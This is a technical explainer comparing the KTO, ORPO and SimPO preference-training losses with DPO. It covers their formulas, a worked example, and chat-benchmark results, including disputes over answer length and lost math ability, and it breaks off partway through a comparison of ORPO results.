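# KTO, ORPO and SimPO: training language models on preferences without a reference model or paired data

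## DPO and the three loss functions that changed it

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) are methods for training a language model on judgements of its answers. They appeared in February, March and May 2024 as simpler replacements for direct preference optimization (DPO), then a standard method for the same job. Each introduces a new loss function, the number that training reduces. KTO removes DPO's need for paired answers, while ORPO and SimPO remove its need for a reference model.

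A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and therefore to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a distribution over answers. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and then move on to preference training. This second stage usually uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected by a person or another model.

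Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use such pairs. Developers first train a separate reward model to score answers. The policy then generates answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximize its score minus a penalty for KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT.

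Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that pairs can train the policy directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. The best policy under RLHF's penalised objective has a known formula, and solving that formula for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt's term cancels. This leaves a loss that contains nothing but probabilities from two language models:

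$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. For a given prompt, the policy gives answer y probability π_θ(y), and the reference model gives it probability π_ref(y). The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

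### What the reference model does and what it costs

DPO's implicit reward, s(y) = β log(π_θ/π_ref), is computed from the policy's own probabilities and measures how they have changed from the SFT model's. An answer that was already probable under the SFT model gets a positive reward only if the policy has since made it more probable. Each training step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest updates where the implicit rewards rank the two answers wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss has no separate KL term; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL penalty enters implicitly through the reference model. β sets the penalty's strength. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to reduce the loss by the same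 amount.

DPO's reference model is a second model that has to be kept in memory and run on every answer. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, say this doubles both memory use and processing time. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, counted four forward passes (runs of a text through a network) per pair of answers with a reference model and two without.

Removing the reference model saves far less than half of the time and memory that training takes, because a frozen model doesn't need gradients or optimizer state, which account for much of the total. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs with roughly 20% less run time and about 10% less peak memory than a standard DPO implementation. The paper adds that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the software ran the reference model's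 passes separately from training, which is not standard practice.

ORPO and SimPO are reference-free, while standard KTO keeps the frozen reference model but does not need paired data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) classifies the three methods the same way.

Training without a reference-based reward was also not new in 2024. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) appeared in April 2023, a month before DPO. It scores each answer by its log probability divided by its length. Its loss penalises the model whenever a worse answer scores higher than a better one, and adds an SFT term on the best answer. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses the undivided log probability and requires the better answer to lead by a fixed margin. Its SFT term keeps the policy near its starting point without an extra copy of the weights.

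CPO, which Xu and colleagues developed for machine translation in January 2024, replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution, so that the reference terms cancel, and again adds an SFT term. Their proof that this approximates DPO assumes a reference model that matches the preferred answers perfectly, but the SFT copy that DPO uses in practice does not.

### KTO: one answer at a time

Preference pairs are scarce and expensive to collect. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is cheaper, and many products gather such signals anyway. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data, in which each example consists of a prompt, one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. With r = log(π_θ/π_ref), the loss is

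$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

DPO compares the chosen answer's reward with the rejected answer's. KTO trains on unpaired answers, so it compares each answer's reward with a reference point, z₀ (not the reference model). In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average of r over the policy's own answers. The intuition is that raising the reward of desirable answers indiscriminately also raises the KL divergence, so the policy makes no progress unless it learns what specifically makes those answers desirable.

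Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO therefore estimates it from the current batch by pairing the first prompt with the second answer, the second prompt with the third answer, and so on, with the last prompt paired with the first answer. It sets z₀ for the whole batch to the mean of r over these mismatched pairs, or to zero if the mean is negative. The original pairs would give a poor estimate because people have often chosen those answers as notably good or bad, so their rewards are unusually large. The estimate requires one more forward pass, and KTO treats it as a constant during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased. If the model has already had SFT on the same desirable answers, they advise skipping the estimate and setting z₀ to zero.

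KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. According to the theory, people measure outcomes against a reference point, respond less to each further step away from it, and feel losses more than equal gains. In their experiments with gambles, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing response, but replaces the theory's power curve with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable.

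KTO represents loss aversion only through two weights, λ_D and λ_U. Both are 1 by default, so KTO as most people would run it is not loss-averse, and the weights serve mainly to balance uneven data. For example, with one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The loss is thus inspired by the psychology more than derived from it, and they think it almost certain that people judge text differently from monetary gambles.

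KTO's logistic curve makes an example's effect on the policy proportional to σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), where z is the reward r minus the reference point z₀. This factor peaks at 0.25 when z is zero and falls towards zero on both sides. If β is 0.1 and a desirable answer's reward is 50 below the reference point, the factor is 0.0066, less than 3% of the peak. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model ranks it, up to a maximum. The current version of the KTO paper, which revises the proofs, states that an example's contribution tends to zero as z grows in either direction, provided that the gradient of the answer's log probability stays bounded.

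Very easy and very hard examples thus have little effect on training. Losing the easy ones is harmless. A hard example, such as a "desirable" answer to which the policy assigns a very low probability, may be mislabeled, in which case it is better not to learn from it. But it may also be correct and difficult, in which case the model underfits. The loss does not distinguish between these cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest reducing underfitting with a lower β and more passes through the data. They recommend KTO for binary or unbalanced feedback, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

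*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also gives a theorem about raters who contradict one another. Suppose 60% prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. With β = 0.1, the policy that minimises DPO's loss still makes B the likelier answer if the reference model favoured B by a factor of more than about 58. A KTO update with equal weights moves probability towards A. This contrast slightly favours KTO, because it compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO step. DPO's updates also move towards A at first, but stop once the gap in implicit reward reflects the 60–40 split. The reference model then keeps the policy from moving further, as intended.

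Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. This version used less memory but did not work as well as standard KTO.

### ORPO: preference training inside SFT

Hong and colleagues began with a weakness of SFT. Its loss rewards high probability for the example answers but has no penalty for any particular bad answer. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen answers from a public dialogue dataset, the model learned to produce dialogue in general, both good and bad. The log probabilities of the rejected answers rose along with those of the chosen ones, and sometimes overtook them.

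Their remedy is to add a penalty to SFT and leave out the separate preference stage. Let P(y) be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, in other words the exponential of its average log probability, and let odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)). Then

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second part falls as the odds of the chosen answer grow relative to those of the rejected one. Since P is an average per token, these are the odds of a typical token, not of the whole answer, whose probability is usually tiny.

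ORPO needs only one training stage because its loss combines an SFT term, which teaches the task and the style, with an odds-ratio term, which keeps the probability of rejected answers low. DPO's loss only compares answers, relative to a reference model that should already be competent, so SFT has to come first. Both of ORPO's terms use only the policy's current probabilities, so it needs no frozen reference model. When OPT-350M was trained with ORPO, the log probabilities of the chosen answers behaved much as they had under SFT alone, while those of the rejected answers now fell.

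The balance depends on λ. On Mistral 7B, a λ of 0.1 kept the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers close together, with those of the chosen answers rising. At 0.5, the chosen answers' probabilities still rose, while those of the rejected answers fell. At 1.0, both fell and the gap between them widened.

ORPO uses odds rather than plain probabilities because, for the same two values of P, the log odds ratio spreads over a wider range than the log probability ratio, so a smaller gap between the two values is enough to lower the loss. Hong and colleagues argue that with a probability ratio, a model that has not yet adapted to the task would suppress the tokens of rejected answers too severely and might degenerate. In their comparison, the probability ratio quickly drove the rejected answers' average log probability below −4, whereas the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun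 to overfit.

Although ORPO needs only one stage, Meng and colleagues got better results in their baseline runs when they started it from an SFT model rather than the untuned one.

### SimPO: the average log probability as reward

SimPO keeps the pairs and the outline of DPO's loss, and changes the reward. An answer's score is its average log probability under the policy, multiplied by β:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y)}{|y|}$$

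where a(y) is the average log probability, |y| the number of tokens in an answer and γ the target margin.

Meng and colleagues favor this reward because it matches how a model generates text. A finished system answers users with the policy alone, without a reference model, and they treat the average log probability as an approximate guide to what the policy will produce. DPO rewards movement relative to the reference model, so it can satisfy its own loss while the rejected answer still has the higher average log probability. Meng and colleagues tested this on the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Among the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a higher average log probability for the rejected answer. SimPO uses the average log probability as its reward, so the two rankings always agree.

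This count shows that a mismatch exists, but not that it does harm. DPO's loss is not designed to make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one in absolute terms. Chat systems also commonly sample one token at a time, whereas average log probability is used to rank finished or partial answers, as in beam search, which keeps several candidates going at once. Only tests of the trained models can show whether reducing the mismatch improves their answers.

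Every token adds a negative number to an answer's log probability, so long answers have low sums. SimPO divides by length to correct for this. Without the division, when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the loss forces the model to inflate the probabilities of the chosen answer's tokens to compensate. Meng and colleagues found that a model trained this way produced long, repetitive output.

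The target margin γ is the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Learning continues past this margin, but γ shifts the loss curve so that a pair with a small lead in the right direction still has a strong effect on training. As γ increased, the model ranked a larger share of unseen pairs correctly, but the quality of its answers improved and then declined, and the average likelihood of the chosen answers fell. Developers therefore have to tune γ by hand. The paper's runs used γ values from 0.3 to 1.6, with β at 2 or 2.5. These β values are much larger than in DPO because differences per token are small.

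Most parts of SimPO's loss appeared in earlier work. It uses the length-normalized score of Yuan and colleagues and the logistic form of DPO, and its margin has a precedent in the work of Zhao and colleagues. SimPO omits the SFT term that both the Yuan and Zhao losses included, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models to prevent drift.

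### One pair under four losses

A small example shows how the losses differ. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and a log probability of −20 under the policy and −22 under the reference model. The rejected answer has 10 tokens and a log probability of −12 under the policy and −11 under the reference model. Both answers average −1.1 per token under the reference model. Training has since moved the policy's averages to −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one.

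| Loss | Settings | Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.1 × (−20 + 22) = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−12 + 11) = −0.1 | 0.554 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | 2 × (−20/20) = −2.0 | 2 × (−12/10) = −2.4 | 1.037 |
| ORPO | λ = 0.1 | log odds = −0.54 | log odds = −0.84 | 1.055 |
| KTO | β = 0.1, z₀ = 0.5, both weights 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0.463 for each answer |

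The values in the last column are not comparable because each loss has its own scale, so it is more useful to look at how each is calculated. Under DPO, the chosen answer leads by 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554. Under SimPO, it leads by 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the margin, so the loss is −log σ(−0.6) = 1.037. Without the margin, the SimPO loss would be 0.513.

Nearly all of ORPO's loss comes from the SFT term, which is 1.0, based on the chosen answer's average log probability. The rest is a tenth of the odds-ratio penalty of 0.554, which matches DPO's loss to three decimals only by coincidence. KTO scores each answer separately. The chosen answer is 1.5 above the reference point and the rejected answer is 1.5 below it, so each contributes 1 − σ(0.15), or 0.463. These contributions would be the same if the two answers belonged to different prompts.

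All four rank this pair correctly. The plain sum of log probabilities ranks it incorrectly, with the chosen answer at −20 and the rejected one at −12, only because the chosen answer is twice as long. The preference terms of SLiC-HF and CPO use that sum, so they would strongly update the policy on a pair it already ranks correctly per token. DPO doesn't divide by length, but the reference model's log probability also falls with length, so subtracting it removes most of the effect. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, DPO's reward partly offset the length bias, but less than explicit division did.

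## Chat benchmark results and the dispute over answer length

The three papers supported their loss functions mainly with chat benchmarks, in which a language model acts as judge and compares a trained model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Most of the evidence came from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both are cheap substitutes for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by human votes. Each visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and picks the better answer.

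### How the benchmarks score answers

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple English prompts. GPT-4 Turbo and the model under test each answer every prompt, and a judge model, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

This score depends heavily on how much a model writes. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. Their remedy was to fit a regression to the judge model's verdicts on each tested model:

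$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + c\,d\big)$$

Here a is the tested model's general strength relative to the opponent, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and d is the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficients b and c measure how much length and difficulty affect the model's chances of winning. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

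With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A Mistral model trained with KTO dropped eight places on the leaderboard, and so did one trained with DPO.

The correction is incomplete. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scored from 21.6% to 33.8%, depending on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 model varied between 23% and 29% as the target length changed. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But the variation is about as large as the differences the 2024 papers reported between loss functions.

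Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues selected them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, as described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. Each model's answers are compared with those of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution first and then compares the two answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice, once with each answer first, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Resampling these judgments gives a 95% confidence interval for the win rate.

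Arena-Hard originally had no length correction. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they added a correction for length and formatting, the model scored slightly lower with the instruction than without it, 39.8 against 41.7.

Human voters respond to style too. When LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, corrected its ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. A judge model that scores long answers higher is therefore partly reproducing human taste. Whether a benchmark should remove that preference depends on whether the extra text helps the reader, which a regression on length cannot determine.

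In 2026, scores on both benchmarks are mostly of historical interest. The opponents are GPT-4 models from 2023, and by September 2024 a 9-billion-parameter model was beating both of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* database entry lists 72 models, led by two OpenAI models from September 2024. Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, describes Arena-Hard as static, without human labels and not representative of Arena's own site. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) documents how researchers have gamed automatic benchmarks of this kind. Length correction is still used. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranks models by side-by-side comparisons and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

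The high correlations with Chatbot Arena come from comparing models that differ widely in size and maker. They are weaker evidence that a benchmark can rank two copies of one model trained with different losses, which is the comparison the 2024 papers made.

### KTO's and ORPO's own comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models, from Pythia 1.4B to Llama 30B. GPT-4 judged each model's answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness against the example answers that SFT would have used as targets, not against the other method's answers. When both methods were applied after SFT, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7B and 30B, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

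The comparison without SFT favours KTO, because DPO normally follows SFT, and without it the DPO models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO's ability to do without SFT on the 13B and 30B Llama models is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that KTO gives better answers than DPO applied after SFT. Matching DPO at the smaller sizes is also a modest achievement, because in the same set-up DPO and other existing methods brought virtually no gain over SFT alone in models of up to 7B.

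The paper's test of unbalanced data bears more directly on KTO's purpose. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama 7B, which left one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, and raised the weight λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO, although most of the undesirable answers no longer had a desirable counterpart. In a second test, on Mistral 7B, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT targets, while DPO trained on all the data won 60.0%. The margins of error overlap, but KTO clearly worked without paired answers.

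On 214 prompts, human raters preferred the KTO model's answer to the SFT target 72.9% of the time and preferred the DPO model's answer to the SFT target 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on only about two-thirds of individual answers. The human result is good evidence for KTO on this one model and dataset, but the broader claim about sizes from 1B to 30B relies on GPT-4's judgments.

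Hong and colleagues reported a 12.20% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for a Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO. This is a raw score, because they published in March 2024, a month before the length correction appeared. Zephyr-β, an existing public model trained from the same Mistral model with SFT and DPO, scored 10.99%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, and the ORPO model had the advantage of cleaned preference data. Trained on the uncleaned data, ORPO scored 11.33%.

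DPO did far worse in Hong and colleagues' own runs. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 0.78% with DPO and 6.35% with ORPO, and they could not evaluate the output of their DPO version of Llama 2 7B. DPO worked for Zephyr-β, which is also a 7B model, so these results probably have more to do with a poor set-up than with a weakness in DPO's loss.

The ORPO paper also reports how often ORPO beat DPO on small OPT models. The judge was a reward model trained for the paper on the same preference dataset.

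| Model size | ORPO's win rate over DPO, HH-RLHF dialogues | ORPO's win rate over DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO's advantage grew with model size on both datasets, but much less on UltraFeedback. Results from three small models are weak evidence of a trend. In SimPO's paper, which used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ORPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings.

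### SimPO's four settings

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in the three papers. In their two Base settings, they ran SFT on the untuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models using public data, then trained them on the pairs in UltraFeedback. In the two Instruct settings, they started from the versions that Mistral and Meta had tuned for chat. They sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself, scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model, and used the best and worst as the pair.

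Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
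| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO scored higher than DPO in every column. The paper's abstract reports gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The first figure comes from Mistral-Base and the second from Llama-3-Base, both settings with a weak starting model. On Llama-3-Instruct, the strongest of the four, SimPO led DPO by 33.8 to 32.6 on Arena-Hard. The confidence intervals, 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO and 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO, overlap substantially. They cover only the variation in judgments, and repeating the training could add more variation.

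KTO and ORPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 throughout, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO ahead of DPO on nearly the same task. They too took a Mistral 7B model after SFT on UltraChat, the dataset used in the Base settings, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 12.5% for KTO, 7.8% for DPO and 5.0% for ORPO. The raw win rates of Meng and colleagues on Mistral-Base were 9.1% for KTO, 12.5% for DPO and 12.2% for ORPO.

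Tuning probably explains part of the reversal. Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, ten times DPO's usual rate. Meng and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method, but tried nothing above 10⁻⁶. They also used a different optimizer from the original KTO experiments. A lead of a few points in one paper is weak evidence about the loss itself, because the same loss can move from first place to last of three on almost the same model and data.

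In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct runs, using ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, to choose the preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. Both gains were larger than the 4.4-point gap between the two methods in the earlier runs. The raw win rates were equal, at 47.5%, so SimPO's lead on that benchmark came entirely from the length correction, which favored its shorter answers. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led by 36.5 to 35.2. Meng and colleagues concluded that the choice of algorithm matters less with a strong starting model and good data.

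Their September 2024 runs on Google's Gemma 2 9B followed the same pattern. On Arena-Hard, the original model scored 40.8, the DPO version 58.9 and the best SimPO version 59.1. Two other SimPO runs, with slightly different learning rates, scored 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO kept a clearer lead over DPO, 72.4% to 67.8%.

Meng and colleagues then entered the SimPO model in Chatbot Arena, where it placed 25th and the original Gemma model placed 36th. By 16 September 2024 it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The ranking is valuable evidence because it came from human votes, while the researchers had used only automatic scores during development. It shows that preference training made Gemma more popular, but not that SimPO worked better than DPO would have. The SimPO model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were also about 17% longer than the original's, and greater length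 may have won it some votes in the Arena. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was much more favorable than its Arena rank, at 72.4% compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

### How much of SimPO's lead was length

Meng and colleagues claimed that SimPO exploits length only minimally, but their figures support this better in some settings than in others. The next table compares SimPO's results with DPO's, with gains in percentage points.

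| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, raw gain | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled gain | Answer length, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard gain | Answer length, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +8.3 | +6.4 | +26% | +6.2 | +11% |
| Mistral-Instruct | +9.9 | +5.3 | +21% | +4.7 | +4% |
| Llama-3-Base | +4.8 | +3.8 | +13% | +7.5 | +25% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | +2.6 | +4.4 | −3% | +1.2 | −5% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the length correction removes almost half of SimPO's raw lead on Mistral-Instruct and about a quarter on Mistral-Base. On Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's, the correction increases the lead. Length therefore inflated SimPO's raw scores in three of the four settings, but a lead of roughly four to six points remained in all four.

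The Arena-Hard results are harder to defend because that benchmark applied no correction for answer length. The paper reports that SimPO's answers there were only around 5% longer. That is true for Mistral-Instruct, but on Llama-3-Base, where SimPO had its headline 7.5-point lead, they were 25% longer. Across the four settings, SimPO's lead over DPO grew with the extra length. Four cases cannot establish that length caused the lead, and better answers may need more words.

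On Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6 to 21.0 with answers about 50% longer, and Meng and colleagues suggested that the benchmark might favour long answers. The AlpacaEval 2 results are consistent with that explanation, since correcting for length cut CPO's win rate from 28.8% to 23.8%. But length alone was not enough to win, since CPO also wrote the longest answers on Arena-Hard in both Base settings and finished far behind SimPO in each.

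Meng and colleagues' strongest evidence that SimPO limits answer length is their claim that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. On Mistral-Instruct, however, SimPO scored 32.1% with the length correction and 34.8% without it. The evidence is also weak because AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length relative to GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which average 2,049 characters. SimPO's average exceeded that only on Mistral-Instruct, so in the other three settings its answers could be longer than DPO's and still benefit from the correction. DPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than its raw one in all four settings.

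SimPO depended on length normalization. Without it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral-Base, below DPO's 15.1%, and answers grew by about a quarter. For Mistral-Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% even though answers became slightly shorter, so longer answers do not explain that drop.

Meng and colleagues also tried dividing DPO's implicit reward by answer length while keeping the reference model. On Mistral-Base this raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, so most of SimPO's 6.4-point gain over DPO was possible with a reference model. On Mistral-Instruct the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the UltraFeedback pairs used for Mistral-Base, whereas the chosen and rejected answers sampled for Mistral-Instruct are similar in length.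 SimPO's lead on Mistral-Instruct must come from something else. The target margin explains little of it, since SimPO still scored 30.9% there with the margin set to zero.

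## Lost skills, drift and comparisons by other researchers

A model can improve on chat benchmarks while getting worse at other tasks. After Meng and colleagues released their SimPO versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, users reported that the models scored below the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers then repeated the training at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model.

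| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | none | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, released version | 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

SimPO's best Llama 3 result on AlpacaEval 2 came from a model that had lost 21 points on GSM8K and almost 7 on MMLU. Training at half the learning rate preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability and general knowledge, but produced only about two-thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

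Gemma 2 9B showed no such trade-off. The original model scored 87.4 on GSM8K and 72.7 on MMLU, and the released SimPO version scored 88.0 and 72.2. Even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the scores were 87.4 and 71.5. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models but did not identify it.

### DPO lost mathematics too

The SimPO paper's main runs show that other methods had the problem too. The next table gives GSM8K scores for the four settings. The models saw five solved problems before each question, but none in the tests above, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

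| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 |
| KTO | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 |
| ORPO | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 |

DPO lost 19 points on Llama-3-Instruct despite its reference model, slightly more than SimPO lost, but SimPO did clearly worse than DPO on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base. By contrast, in all four settings, MMLU scores changed by less than two points for DPO, KTO and SimPO, and SimPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

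ORPO raised GSM8K scores in both Base settings and lowered them by about four points in both Instruct settings. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's resilience to the SFT term in its loss function, and they tested this by adding such a term to SimPO. In the July 2024 version of Llama-3-Instruct, the added term raised GSM8K from 55.65 to 64.06, close to the original model's 68.69. It also lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%, below DPO's 48.2%.

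The other methods in those runs follow the same pattern. Every method that kept GSM8K above 60, including KTO, which has no SFT term, stayed below 42% on AlpacaEval 2, while every method that exceeded 45% on AlpacaEval 2 fell below 57 on GSM8K. In this second group, SimPO scored 5.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about one point higher on GSM8K. The drop in math scores may therefore depend more on how strongly training changed the model than on the choice between DPO and SimPO.

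Meng and colleagues offer several possible causes, including the training data, the settings and a mismatch in the tests' prompt format. Another is that a preference loss can widen the gap between two answers without making the chosen one more likely. This would be particularly harmful in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5".

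### Two papers disagree about ORPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues also measured GSM8K performance after training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, as in the Mistral-Base setting. ORPO ranked last in their results but first in the SimPO paper.

| Model | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 28.13 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 21.76 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 38.51 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 42.15 |

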